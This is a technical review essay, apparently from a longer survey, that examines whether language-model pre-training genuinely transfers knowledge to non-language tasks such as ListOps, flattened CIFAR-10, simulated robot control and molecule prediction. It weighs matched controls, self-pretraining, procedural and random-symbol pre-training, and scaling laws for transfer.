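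The 58.7 is the mean for T5, BERT, BART and GPT-2. The 29.0 comes from the Long Range Arena benchmark. In the bottom row of their main results table, Tay and colleagues give the average score on each task over eleven models, which is 29 for ListOps and 41 for flattened CIFAR-10. Ballout and colleagues report the same averages as 29.0 and 41.0. (The eleven image scores actually average 41.4, so the last digit of "41.0" is left over from rounding.)

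Those eleven models are an ordinary transformer and ten variants designed to reduce the computation attention needs on long inputs, for example by letting each token attend only to its neighbours. Four of the variants scored between 15.8 and 18.0 percent on ListOps, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The other seven models scored between 33.7 and 37.3 percent, averaging 36.0. Including the four variants that barely learned the task therefore accounts for about 7 of the 29.7 points between the two headline numbers.

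The two averages also come from different data, with expressions of 200 to 500 tokens for the pre-trained models and up to 2,000 for the benchmark's models. This probably matters little, because T5 scored 64.2 percent on the long version, about a point less than on the short one, and the best transformer trained from scratch scored 37.3 percent on the long version and 39.5 percent on the short one.

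The models differ much more in size and training. Tay and colleagues gave their ListOps models six layers, which by the published dimensions contain about 19 million weights, and trained them for 5,000 steps. Ballout and colleagues' four models have between 110 and 220 million weights. In the rerun of the frozen-transformer study, GPT-2 trained on ListOps for up to 300,000 steps, though with only eight expressions per step. The benchmark's settings suited its purpose of comparing eleven designs under the same conditions.

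On images, T5-Base is about 2,000 times as large as the benchmark's models, which have three very narrow layers and roughly 100,000 weights. The benchmark's models also receive each brightness value as a separate symbol, with no indication that 127 is closer to 128 than to 255. Tay and colleagues observed that most of them had trouble learning this order. Ballout and colleagues' models, by contrast, started with number vectors already learned from text.

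Modest changes to the transformer's design overturned the result. When Tay and colleagues replaced the ordinary transformer's input vectors with a small convolutional network, its score on flattened CIFAR-10 rose from 42.4 to 75.3 percent. When they instead gave it the relative positions of the pixels in two dimensions, its score rose to 61.7. T5, which was pre-trained on text, scored 58.5. Both changes defeat the purpose of the benchmark, which is to make a model learn the picture's layout without being given it, but they show that the original 42.4 is a poor measure of the limits of training from scratch.

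Zimerman and Wolf (2023) make the same point with smaller changes in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*. They altered attention to favour nearby tokens and vary smoothly with distance, which considerably improved transformers' scores on the benchmark without adding trainable weights.

### The same networks with and without text

Two comparisons with matched controls give very different results from the published averages. One comes from the rerun with GPT-2. In the other, *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) compared Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million weights trained on a large collection of text, with a copy that started from random weights.

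| Comparison | ListOps, with text | ListOps, without | Flattened CIFAR-10, with text | Flattened CIFAR-10, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averages over different networks | 58.7% | 29.0% | 60.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-2 and its random twin | 56.3% | 57.6% | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| Pythia 70M and its random twin | 43.1% | 41.2% | 67.4% | 52.6% |

On ListOps, a gain of nearly 30 points becomes a loss of 1.3 in one pair and a gain of 1.9 in the other. On flattened CIFAR-10, a gain of 19 points shrinks to 6 in one pair and 15 in the other.

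GPT-2 appears in both Ballout and colleagues' study and Rothermel and colleagues' rerun, so the results can be compared more directly. Ballout and colleagues' pre-trained GPT-2 scored 43.2 percent on short ListOps expressions, while Rothermel and colleagues' tuned GPT-2, which had no language pre-training, scored 57.6 percent on long ones. Both scored 62.0 percent on flattened CIFAR-10. The two studies fed in the data differently, so this doesn't mean that pre-training did harm. But the model without pre-training did at least as well as the one that was thought to benefit from general knowledge.

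T5, BERT and BART are harder to judge because these studies don't include versions of them trained from scratch. They score five to eight points higher on ListOps than the tuned GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, they can use what comes after a token as well as what comes before it, which probably helps with nested lists. The published results that Amos and colleagues collected include a score of 63.1 percent for MEGA, about a point below T5. MEGA is a transformer variant that adds a moving average over the sequence, and it was trained from scratch on the long expressions. It isn't a matched control for T5, but its score shows that a model can get into the sixties on ListOps without knowledge from text.

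So GPT-2 and Pythia show hardly any gain on ListOps to support the idea that models learn to reason about hierarchical data from text. T5 may still have learned something about hierarchy from text, but we can't tell from its score without a twin to compare it with.

### Pre-training on the task's own data

In all these comparisons, the pre-trained model had two advantages. It had seen a large amount of outside text, and it had been trained to predict parts of its input before it had to give any answers. Amos and colleagues separated the two with self-pretraining, which uses only the inputs of the task's own training set. For flattened CIFAR-10, they hid half the pixels of each training picture, trained a network to fill them in, and then trained the same network on the labels. In a second version, the network first learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it.

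The gains from self-pretraining look very large. An ordinary transformer of the same size as the benchmark's went from 36.4 to 59.8 percent on ListOps. On flattened CIFAR-10, it went from 42.4 percent to 74.2 percent when pretrained to predict hidden pixels, and to 76.0 percent when pretrained to predict the next pixel. In Path-X, a model has to decide whether a dashed line connects two points in a picture of 16,384 pixels. None of the benchmark's models had done better than guessing, but the ordinary transformer reached 88 percent with self-pretraining.

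However, the lower ListOps and CIFAR-10 scores are again the ones that Tay and colleagues published. Some of the improvement must come from other changes, because Amos and colleagues searched for good learning rates and batch sizes for their own models and changed how the network combines its final vectors into an answer. Their own from-scratch runs are a better baseline. They tested a somewhat larger transformer with rotary position encoding, a common method that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Self-pretraining raised its score from 47.9 to 61.5 percent on ListOps, from 75.0 to 86.0 on flattened CIFAR-10, and from 84.7 to 93.0 on Path-X, which it could also learn from scratch. The gains are about half as large as the headline ones on ListOps and a third as large on flattened CIFAR-10, but they are still bigger than most gains from text.

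Longer training does not explain the gains. The transformer scored 75.0 percent when it learned the labels during all 150 passes through the pictures, and 84.5 percent when it used the first 30 of those passes to practice filling in hidden pixels.

The ListOps gain may come from learning how the expressions are built, such as where lists tend to open and close. The digits in the expressions are random, so a network can rarely work out a hidden one. It would have learned the structure from ListOps itself.

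After pre-training on an enormous amount of text, Pythia reached 67.4 percent on flattened CIFAR-10. A transformer with roughly 100,000 weights, trained only on the task's own images, reached 74 to 76 percent. The larger transformer, trained from scratch, also beat Pythia by 4.9 points on ListOps and 7.6 on images. The models differ in design, and Pythia can use only earlier parts of the sequence, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of text, but they do show that beating a model trained from scratch can be a low bar.

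Self-pretraining is surprisingly effective even where outside text should help most. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested it on ten text classification datasets with ELECTRA, a small relative of BERT with 14 million weights. They measured the benefit as a share of what a ready-made ELECTRA, pre-trained on Wikipedia and books, gains over random weights:

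benefit = (self-pretrained − random) ÷ (ready-made − random)

On sorting news articles by topic, the model scored 91.75 percent when trained from random weights, 93.72 percent with ready-made pretraining and 94.34 percent with self-pretraining. Self-pretraining's gain over random weights was therefore about 131 percent of the ready-made model's gain. Across the ten datasets, this figure averaged 104 percent, and self-pretraining scored higher than the ready-made model on seven, even though each dataset contains only between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of text and the ready-made model was pretrained on about 16 gigabytes.

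A ratio like this becomes erratic when the ready-made model gains little, as it does for news topics, so the individual results are more informative than the average. Self-pretraining achieved 77 percent of the ready-made model's gain on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a task where pre-training matters a lot. On question answering, recognizing names and common-sense completion, the figure was between about 40 and 80 percent, depending on the task and the network. Outside knowledge has more room to help on these tasks, and it did help.

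Krishna and colleagues also tested whether a network has to pre-train on the same examples it is later fine-tuned on. They split four of the datasets into halves, pre-trained on one half, and fine-tuned on either that half or the other. Using the same half twice gave no consistent advantage, so pre-training taught the network something about that kind of text and not just about the particular examples.

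The self-pretrained and ready-made models were both right about 90 percent of the time at recognizing paraphrased questions. But on 8.9 percent of the questions exactly one of them was right, compared with 4.6 to 5.3 percent for two models that shared the same pre-training. The two kinds of pre-training therefore seem to have taught the models partly different things. Krishna and colleagues say that their results don't rule out the transfer of knowledge and only put in doubt how much of the gain it explains.

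### The gain that remains on images

A believer in general knowledge can reply that the controls have not removed the gain everywhere. The gain remains in both matched pairs on flattened CIFAR-10, and photographs are further from language than nested arithmetic is. It also remains on Pathfinder, a shorter version of the dashed-line task with 1,024-pixel pictures. Pythia scored 80.1 percent on Pathfinder and its random counterpart scored 74.3 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

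The 15-point gain for Pythia on images is probably overstated. Amos and colleagues list a single learning rate per task for Pythia, and the one for images, 0.00007, is very low, which may suit pre-trained weights better than random ones. The randomly initialized Pythia reached only 52.6 percent, more than nine points below the randomly initialized GPT-2. The 5.8-point gain for GPT-2, with separately tuned learning rates, is the safer estimate.

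Luo and Shen's matched comparisons support the reply for ordinary colour pictures, which both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B classified better with text pre-training. Copying GPT-2's weights into the transformer part of a system that locates objects in photographs also raised that system's average precision from 36.2 to 38.3.

Llama's large gains, of up to 15.4 points, need some caution because Llama did worse from scratch than the much smaller GPT-2. It scored 79.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 49.3 on CIFAR-100, while GPT-2 scored 86.0 and 58.0. The from-scratch Llama fitted its training pictures almost perfectly but evidently handled new ones poorly. The same training settings don't necessarily suit every network equally well, and a different learning rate or stronger protection against memorizing might have helped Llama here. Against the best from-scratch score in the same experiments, the pre-trained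 Llama's lead falls to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100.

Luo and Shen lacked the computing power to train on ImageNet for more than 150 passes with GPT-2 and 50 with Llama. When training stopped, the pre-trained Llama was still 7.5 points ahead on its training pictures, so part of its lead on new pictures may reflect faster learning.

After these deductions, text pre-training still seems to help with images, by a few points over a decently tuned network that starts from random weights. The gain appears with three networks, in three research groups and with different ways of feeding in the pictures, so it is unlikely to be chance, and pre-training does cause it. But Rothermel and colleagues found no gain on CIFAR-10 in patches, and Luo and Shen found a gain of about one point for GPT-2 on the same photographs in colour.

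### What a matched control has to hold fixed

A matched control needs to start from random weights but have the same design and size as the pre-trained model, and use the same examples, at the same length and with the same split between training and test data. Researchers also need to check that the inputs still contain the information needed to solve the task, which the ListOps inputs did not.

Researchers get tuning wrong more often than any other requirement, because using the same settings for both networks seems fair. They should instead tune each network separately, trying the same range of learning rates and the same number of attempts, and keep the setting that does best on validation data. They should then run each network several times with different seeds, so that readers can compare the gap between the networks with the ordinary variation between runs.

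The length of training should depend on the claim. If the claim is that pre-training on text leads to a better final result, both networks should train until they stop improving on validation data. If the claim is that it makes learning faster, a fixed number of steps is fine, but the experimenter should report the result as one about speed.

Input vectors complicate the comparison because they can also come from pre-training. Ballout and colleagues kept the vectors that their models had learned for numbers, which a control with random vectors would lack. Two more networks would separate the effect of the vectors from that of the layers. One would have pre-trained number vectors and random layers, and the other would have random vectors and pre-trained layers. If the first did as well as the fully pre-trained model, the gain would come from information about the order of the numbers in the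 vectors, not from the attention layers.

A self-pretrained network is a useful second control. Beating a network with random weights shows that pre-training helped, but beating a self-pretrained network of the same design would also show that outside data added something the task's own inputs could not supply. Neither the GPT-2 comparison nor Luo and Shen's comparison on real labels includes this control, and Amos and colleagues did not self-pretrain Pythia.

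The protein task is the largest gap in the controlled evidence. Text pre-training had its clearest advantage there in Lu and colleagues' single runs, but Rothermel and colleagues couldn't easily repeat the task because the released code didn't support it. Ballout and colleagues report 14.2 percent for T5. Their introduction gives "around" 13 percent for the best transformers, while a later table gives 9.0 percent for a transformer trained from scratch, so T5's gain is about one or five percentage points, depending on the comparison.

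## Does the gain depend on training on language?

The best evidence on whether the pre-training data has to be language comes from three successive offline reinforcement learning studies that used nearly the same setup.

### Wikipedia and simulated bodies

Reid and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and ChibiT, to control the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. ChibiT had only three layers and had been pre-trained for six hours on Wikipedia articles. For each robot, they used three records of past behaviour: one from a half-trained controller, one of everything that controller had done while learning, and one that mixed its behaviour with an expert's.

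A three-layer network trained from scratch averaged 74.7 over the nine records, ChibiT 78.3 and GPT-2 80.1. ChibiT came within two points of its best score in 36 to 48 minutes, while the network trained from scratch took about three hours. These comparisons are imperfect because Reid and colleagues took the 74.7 from an earlier paper, averaged only three runs for each pre-trained model, and timed the two networks with different implementations. More than half of GPT-2's gain came from the Hopper task.

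The pre-trained models also had higher average scores on all four Atari games, but on Breakout the gain of 13 to 20 points was much smaller than the variation between runs.

The weights learned from text did not produce the gain by themselves. When Reid and colleagues froze ChibiT's attention and feedforward weights, its score on the half-trained Hopper record fell from 82.1 to 57.7. The frozen model did worse than the network trained from scratch on all three bodies.

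Reid and colleagues also tried ImageGPT, a network similar to GPT-2 but trained to predict the pixels of pictures one at a time. It averaged 3.7 on a scale where random actions score 0. They suggested that language and records of movement are both naturally sequential, while a picture becomes a sequence only when someone lays its rows end to end.

ImageGPT's score of 3.7 is too low to show that language is special. A network with random weights scored in the seventies, and ImageGPT should have done about as well if pictures had merely taught it nothing useful for control. Something about its weights must have stopped it from learning the task, so we learn little about what text contributes by comparing language models with it. Pre-training on pictures isn't harmful in general, since it helped Lu and colleagues' frozen networks on several tasks.

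### Why the image model failed

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, repeated part of the experiment without two extra training objectives that Reid and colleagues had used to help the pre-trained models. Takagi compared GPT-2 with a network of the same design and size that started from random weights, which is a better control than a three-layer network. On the half-trained records, GPT-2 scored well above the control on Hopper (79.5 to 67.7), but the two were nearly equal on HalfCheetah (48.4 to 48.6) and Walker2d (71.2 to 71.0). So the gain appeared on one body out of three, though Takagi ran each comparison only twice.

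Part of ImageGPT's trouble came from gradient clipping, a common safeguard against overly large training steps. The gradient is a list of numbers, and if its norm, or overall size, exceeds a limit, here 0.25, clipping shrinks every entry by the same factor to bring the norm down to that limit. If one entry is 100 and another is 0.1, clipping turns them into about 0.25 and 0.00025, so a few huge entries can leave the rest too small to have much effect. ImageGPT's gradients were close to the limit, while those of the other networks stayed below it. Most of the norm of ImageGPT's gradients came from the first layer normalization.

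Takagi then turned off clipping and trained ImageGPT for a quarter of the usual time. Its predictions of the recorded actions became much more accurate, but its scores barely improved. Clipping was therefore a minor cause of its low scores, and the main cause is still unknown.

Another of Takagi's experiments is harder to interpret. The networks normally receive the last 20 time steps as input. When Takagi gave them only the current one, GPT-2 still averaged 81.3 on Hopper, while the network with random initial weights averaged −0.3. On HalfCheetah, the random network did slightly better, with 49.2 against 47.9. Takagi hypothesizes that language pre-training gives a network "context-like information" that makes up for the missing steps.

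It is hard to see what that information could be, because no text records the recent positions of a simulated leg. A simpler possibility is that a twelve-layer network with random weights sometimes fails to train in this setting, and pre-trained weights avoid the failure. Copying a single layer from GPT-2 into the random network sped up learning on Hopper, and this worked for eleven of the twelve layers.

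### Random symbols in place of Wikipedia

*Pre-Training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with meaningless symbols. Most of them came from a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. For each of 100 symbols, a program draws 100 random numbers, one for each possible successor, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

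P(next = j | now = i) = exp(uᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢₖ)

Here uᵢⱼ is the random number for moving from symbol i to symbol j. The program keeps the transition probabilities fixed, picks a first symbol at random and then draws one symbol after another. With three symbols and the random numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the successors would have probabilities of 23, 46 and 31 percent. With 100 symbols and random numbers between 0 and 1, the range used in a related part of the study, each successor has a probability of roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percent, so the sequences are close to pure noise.

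The study pre-trained ChibiT's three-layer design on these sequences and then fine-tuned it on twelve records, adding a fourth simulated body, Ant. It ran everything with 20 random seeds.

| Pre-training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Repeating the current symbol | 70.0 |
| Independent random symbols | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, next symbol depends on the last five | 71.8 |
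| Markov chain, next symbol depends on the last one | 73.6 |

Every kind of meaningless data did at least as well as Wikipedia. Most surprisingly, pre-training on independent random symbols helped with control, even though that data has no grammar, facts or even patterns to learn. Earlier symbols don't help predict later ones, so the best a network can do is give each symbol a probability of 1 percent every time.

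Reid and colleagues reported each run's best score during training. Finding that best point requires trying out the controller, which offline learning is supposed to avoid, so the new study averaged the last four evaluations instead. Measured by best score, the gain from pre-training on Wikipedia was even smaller, at 0.8 points instead of 2.2.

Longer training on the task also helped as much as pre-training on text. The network pre-trained on Wikipedia had trained for 80,000 more steps than the one without pre-training. When the second network was trained on the control records for that many extra steps, it scored 70.7, slightly more than the Wikipedia network. A network pre-trained on Markov chain data for only 20,000 steps did better than both, and 1,000 steps were enough to match Wikipedia.

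The study tried many settings for the Markov chain but only one for Wikipedia, so the Markov chain's lead of 3.7 points may partly reflect better tuning. That doesn't affect the main result, because every Markov chain setting beat Wikipedia.

The benefit extended to a method without a transformer. Conservative Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring, and here it used a small feedforward network. The study pre-trained this network to predict the next state from a state and an action, using invented data. Four or five minutes of this pre-training raised the average score from 78.0 to 84.9. Pre-training on independent random states raised it to 83.7, while further training on the control records did not help.

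The network trained on random states minimizes Σ‖f(s, a) − s′‖², so its best prediction f(s, a) is the average of all the states that followed s and a in the data. When the states are independent, this average is nearly the same for every s and a, so the ideal network would ignore its input and always give about the same answer. That answer contains no useful knowledge of how bodies move, so the benefit probably comes from weights that are easier to train, which is also the study's tentative explanation.

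If random symbols produce the same gain as Wikipedia, the gain would probably have appeared whether or not text contains relevant knowledge. That makes it hard to treat the gain as evidence that text taught the network something about control. However, the study tested random symbols only in small networks, not in one the size of GPT-2, and a larger network could learn more from text.

### Procedural data and other tasks without language

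Text is also unnecessary for the gain in at least one non-language task besides control. When Friedemann and colleagues predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat, first learning to reverse strings helped about 90 percent as much as using a published model trained on 100 million molecules instead of 250,000.

The other results were weaker. On a small sample of a second dataset, pre-training on string reversal lowered the error by 1.9 percent. On a third dataset, with only 642 molecules, four of the five kinds of procedural data raised the average error. The benefit was largest when labelled molecules were scarce, as expected if pre-training gives the networks a better starting point. Too much procedural training reversed the benefit for four of the five kinds, apparently because the networks became too specialized.

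Friedemann and colleagues also cite work led by Zachary Shinnick in which training on sequences from formal languages, such as strings of matching brackets, improved transformers that later learned from pictures. If training on brackets can help a transformer learn from pictures, the gains on CIFAR-10 photographs don't by themselves show that a language model knows anything about the visible world.

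Random symbols are not enough for every task. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on several kinds of procedural data and then on simple algorithmic tasks. In one task, the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of a given symbol. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from 10 to 98 percent. Other data helped more with other tasks. The best data for adding long numbers written backwards came from a cellular automaton, in which a row of 0s and 1s changes step by step according to a fixed rule.

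When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the procedural sequences, performance fell to the level of a network without pre-training. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they shuffled the weights within each layer of the pre-trained networks, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. So in these tasks, unlike in control, the networks had learned particular reusable operations, and neither the operations nor the tasks involved language.

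### Nonsense before language tasks

Procedural data does surprisingly well even on language tasks, where text has the advantage of being the same kind of data. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021), Krishna, Bigham and Lipton pre-trained models on documents made of randomly chosen strings of characters. After fine-tuning, these models wrote summaries nearly as good as those of models pre-trained on real text. Wu and colleagues pre-trained T5-Small only to delete repeated symbols, and it got about 65 percent of the benefit of text pre-training, averaged over six tasks.

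These experiments pre-trained models on nonsense instead of text, then fine-tuned them directly. More recent studies supplement text with such data through pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on procedural data before ordinary training on text. The idea is that simple data could teach useful operations, such as looking up an earlier token, with less training than text requires.

Two kinds of data have attracted the most attention. Hu and colleagues (2025) used sequences of brackets, with up to 128 types of bracket and pairs that may cross. Lee and colleagues (2026) used neural cellular automata, which start with a grid of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. A small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next symbol from its neighbours, and repeating this produces a series of patterns. A program discards patterns that are too simple, as measured by how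 well they compress, and turns the rest into a sequence of tokens.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), reports that training first on brackets lowered perplexity on text by about 2 percent in Hu and colleagues' largest experiment. Training first on cellular automata lowered it by 5.7 percent in Lee and colleagues' largest experiment, which used a model with 1.6 billion weights. Another group reproduced the bracket result under the original conditions but found that it didn't hold consistently across model sizes, languages and ways of splitting text into tokens.

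Jiang and colleagues reported larger savings. They first trained models on tasks such as sorting or removing duplicates, using 0.1 to 0.3 percent as many tokens as in ordinary training. The models then needed 55 percent as much web text to predict it as well as models that skipped the first stage. The figure was 67 percent for computer code and 86 percent for mathematics problems. The largest model had 1.3 billion weights.

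Most of the benefit came from the feedforward layers for natural language and from the attention layers for pure code. The feedforward result is odd because many researchers think those layers store facts, and sorting exercises contain no facts.

### When text competes for the same computing power

Stern and colleagues published the most thorough test of pre-pretraining in October 2026, and their results are mostly negative. They began by reproducing one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. They trained a model with 400 million weights on 164 million tokens from cellular automata and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity was 5.4 percent lower than that of a model trained on the text alone.

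In the original setup, the token vectors start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Stern and colleagues then reduced this to 0.02, the value already used for the rest of the network. The change lowered the text-only model's perplexity by 9.0 percent, more than pre-pretraining on cellular automata had. With the new initialization, the models with and without pre-pretraining were indistinguishable.

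In this experiment, an hour spent on the initialization would have helped more than 164 million tokens of procedural data. The data might still help with better initial weights, because Stern and colleagues didn't search again for the best amount of it. Earlier studies kept the initialization fixed while comparing kinds of data, so some of their gains may also have come from making up for poor initial weights.

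Stern and colleagues therefore tried several initializations in their next experiment, which used a model with 336 million weights. They kept the amount of text fixed and added procedural data, so the pre-pretrained models used more computing power than the text-only ones. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and cellular automata improved text prediction, even compared with the best text-only model. With 1 billion tokens, the advantage disappeared under the best initialization but remained under the others. Evidently, a network can learn something useful about language from procedural data when text is very scarce, but it can also learn this from a billion tokens of text alone.

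Computing power is limited in practice, so the remaining experiments gave every method the same total amount, and training on procedural data left less for text. The experiments covered brackets, cellular automata and an artificial language in which the model looks up the values of names declared earlier. Some also included computer code.

- **Scarce text.** The models had only 100 million tokens of text and could read them repeatedly. Replacing 1, 5 or 10 percent of the computing power with procedural data made text prediction worse every time.
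- **Plentiful text.** Stern and colleagues tried three budgets, the largest nine times the smallest, and looked for the best model size separately for each method. No kind of pre-pretraining was significantly better than text alone, and none showed signs of catching up as the budget grew.
- **Long training.** A model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens. Spending 1 percent of them on brackets or cellular automata improved neither text prediction nor the average score on 22 benchmarks.

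The most informative result comes from the test with scarce text, where training on the same text again worked better than training on new data from a program.

A few benchmark results were exceptions. With the smallest budget and plentiful text, the artificial lookup language raised the average benchmark score from 0.088 to as much as 0.108, and code raised it to 0.104. But a control trained on ordinary web text in the first phase scored 0.106, so little of the improvement came from the data being artificial.

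In a concurrent study, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reached conclusions more favourable to pre-pretraining. According to Stern and colleagues, Yamaguchi's team found benchmark gains from both brackets and cellular automata in larger experiments, but did not claim better text prediction. They also kept the initialization fixed. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence against pre-pretraining is strongest for its effect on text prediction.

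### Skills that perplexity misses

Better text prediction may be the wrong thing to look for. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict the contents of a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. The model reads a series of instructions and predicts what is left. For example, "add A, add B, remove, add C" leaves A and C.

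The stack data amounted to about 1 percent of the tokens in the later training on text. Shinnick and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the smaller model gained 3.9 points out of 100 on a measure of how well its answers matched the correct ones. It predicted text about as well as it did without the stack task, while the larger model did slightly worse.

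The improvement appeared on questions where each step depends on the previous answer, but not consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts. A small change in the task also eliminated it. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item in is the first out, so the same instructions leave B and C. The models trained on queues predicted text equally well but did worse on the questions than models with no pre-pretraining.

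That comparison makes it unlikely that the gain comes only from fixing a badly chosen initialization. If training on the stack task had helped only by moving the weights to a more convenient size, training on the queue task should have had much the same effect. In a direct test on an artificial chain-following task, random weights with the same means and variances as the stack-trained weights performed much worse than the stack-trained weights themselves.

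Two groups disagree about when in training procedural data is useful. Stern and colleagues found that models lose their skill at procedural data as soon as training on text begins. Making such data 5 percent of every batch preserved the skill, so they suggest mixing it in throughout training, but this didn't clearly improve text prediction. Shinnick and colleagues found that mixing was far less effective than a separate phase of procedural data at the start, and that the benefit of this phase survived training on billions of tokens of text.

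Both findings could be correct. A network may lose the ability to predict the final contents of a stack and still keep attention patterns that help it follow a chain of facts. Stern and colleagues measured the first, and Shinnick and colleagues measured the second. Measuring both in the same models, preferably with the better initialization, would help.

### Generic computation without language

The success of procedural data weakens the claim about general knowledge. Random strings contain no facts, so wherever they work as well as text, the facts in the text can't be necessary for the gain. But the same results fit the view that language models learn general ways of processing information. Copying, looking things up and keeping track of a changing state are useful in text, code and many other kinds of data. If strings of brackets can teach some of these operations, text probably can too,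 and a network that learned them from text would have learned something general.

This defence fits Jiang and colleagues' algorithmic tasks, where shuffling the training data removed the benefit, but not control tasks, where independent random symbols helped despite containing no operation to learn. Even where it fits, the operations look like separate skills, because different data helped with different tasks and a stack helped where a queue did harm. Accepting the defence also means giving up the idea that language has a special role, which made the original gains so striking.

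Stern and colleagues found that text beat every substitute when computing power was equal, but they tested the models on language. Predicting English requires knowledge of English words, grammar and facts, which a model can't learn from matching brackets. The result is therefore good evidence that the content of text matters for language tasks, but almost no evidence about whether it matters for tasks involving photographs, proteins or simulated legs.

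Photographs are the most important open case, because text pre-training still gave GPT-2 a gain of 5.8 points on flattened CIFAR-10 after careful tuning. Lu and colleagues' results with frozen networks hint that text may be hard to replace there. Pre-training on strings of random bits gave nearly all the benefit of text on handwritten digits, but less than a sixth of it on CIFAR-10 images split into patches. Those results came from single runs with most weights frozen, and the bits came from only one simple memory task.

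A better experiment would pre-train four copies of one network on equal amounts of data, one on ordinary text, one on stack operations, one on Markov chains and one on independent random symbols. The experimenter would then fine-tune all the weights on flattened photographs, choosing the learning rate separately for each copy. If the random symbols matched the text, the gain on photographs would have the same explanation as the gain on control. If only the stack operations matched it, the network would have needed a particular kind of computation but not language. If text clearly beat all three, that would be the first good evidence that a network learning to classify photographs uses something these simple programs can't teach.

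## How wide the transfer is and whether it grows with scale

The fourth step of the argument is that what a model learned from language is general. If so, it should help in many domains, and larger models, which learn more from their text, should benefit more. Photographs, simulated bodies and nested arithmetic are too few domains to test this. Accuracy is also an awkward measure, because a two-point gain on photographs can't be compared with a two-point gain on protein folds.

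### Transfer measured as data saved

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pre-training as an amount of data. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others from weights pre-trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pre-trained network, they worked out how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that a short formula fits it:

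D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights, excluding the token and position vectors. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million

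Pre-training on text was therefore worth about 142 million characters of Python, or 475 times the amount used for fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is off by a factor of two.

Because α is far below 1, the benefit of pre-training, D_T, grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. With 100 times as much Python, D_T rises only to about 326 million characters, or 11 times the fine-tuning data, down from 475 times. The formula holds only while fine-tuning data is scarce. When Python was plentiful, the smallest networks, with about a million weights, predicted it better without pre-training on text. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", though they did little tuning and said more might have solved the problem.

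*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) compares this formula with one that predicts the error directly:

error = (G + A · p^−a) · f^−b + E

Here p is the number of pre-training tokens plus one, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are positive constants. Pre-training lowers the bracketed term from G + A towards G, which is equivalent to multiplying the fine-tuning data by a fixed factor. In Hernandez and colleagues' formula, that factor falls as fine-tuning data grows. In both formulas, the difference in error between a pre-trained network and one trained from scratch shrinks with more fine-tuning data.

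A test with plentiful data can therefore miss a real benefit. This doesn't show what the benefit consists of, since a mere head start would also fade as the data grew.

### What happens as the network grows

In this experiment, transfer grew with network size. A network ten times as large got about 2.4 times (10^0.38) as much effective data from the same text. When Hernandez and colleagues trained networks on a small, fixed amount of Python, those trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they got larger, while pre-trained ones kept improving.

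The result from Hernandez and colleagues is good evidence that transfer grows with scale, but Python is not very far from English. Programmers write comments and function names in English, and the pre-training text contained some stray Python. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether this stray code explained their result. Before any fine-tuning, the larger networks predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. If the text had contained that much Python, adding the same amount again should have doubled the effective amount. The effective amount rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the text itself.

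Hernandez and colleagues also pre-trained networks on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. In the 40-million-weight example, the fitted values for the mix (k = 210,000 and α = 0.096) give about four times as much effective data as text alone. That is surprisingly little, given how much more C or Java resembles Python than English does. The exponent for size, β, was 0.38 for both kinds of pre-training. They suggest that it depends on the network's design and on the new task. If so, transfer grows with size because larger networks make better use of whatever they were trained on, which is a weaker claim than saying they have acquired more general knowledge.

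### Forecasting without training

Time series are a harder test of breadth. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity use, and forecasters already have strong methods that don't rely on language.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, gave GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 time series written out as digits and had them continue the text, without training either model on the series. They dropped the decimal points, so with two decimal places, 1.23 and 12.3 became "123, 1230". For GPT-3, they also put spaces between the digits so that each became a separate token. They drew about 20 continuations and used the median at each time step as the forecast. On each of three collections of datasets, one of the two language models had the lowest or second-lowest average error when compared with methods that had been fitted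 to the data.

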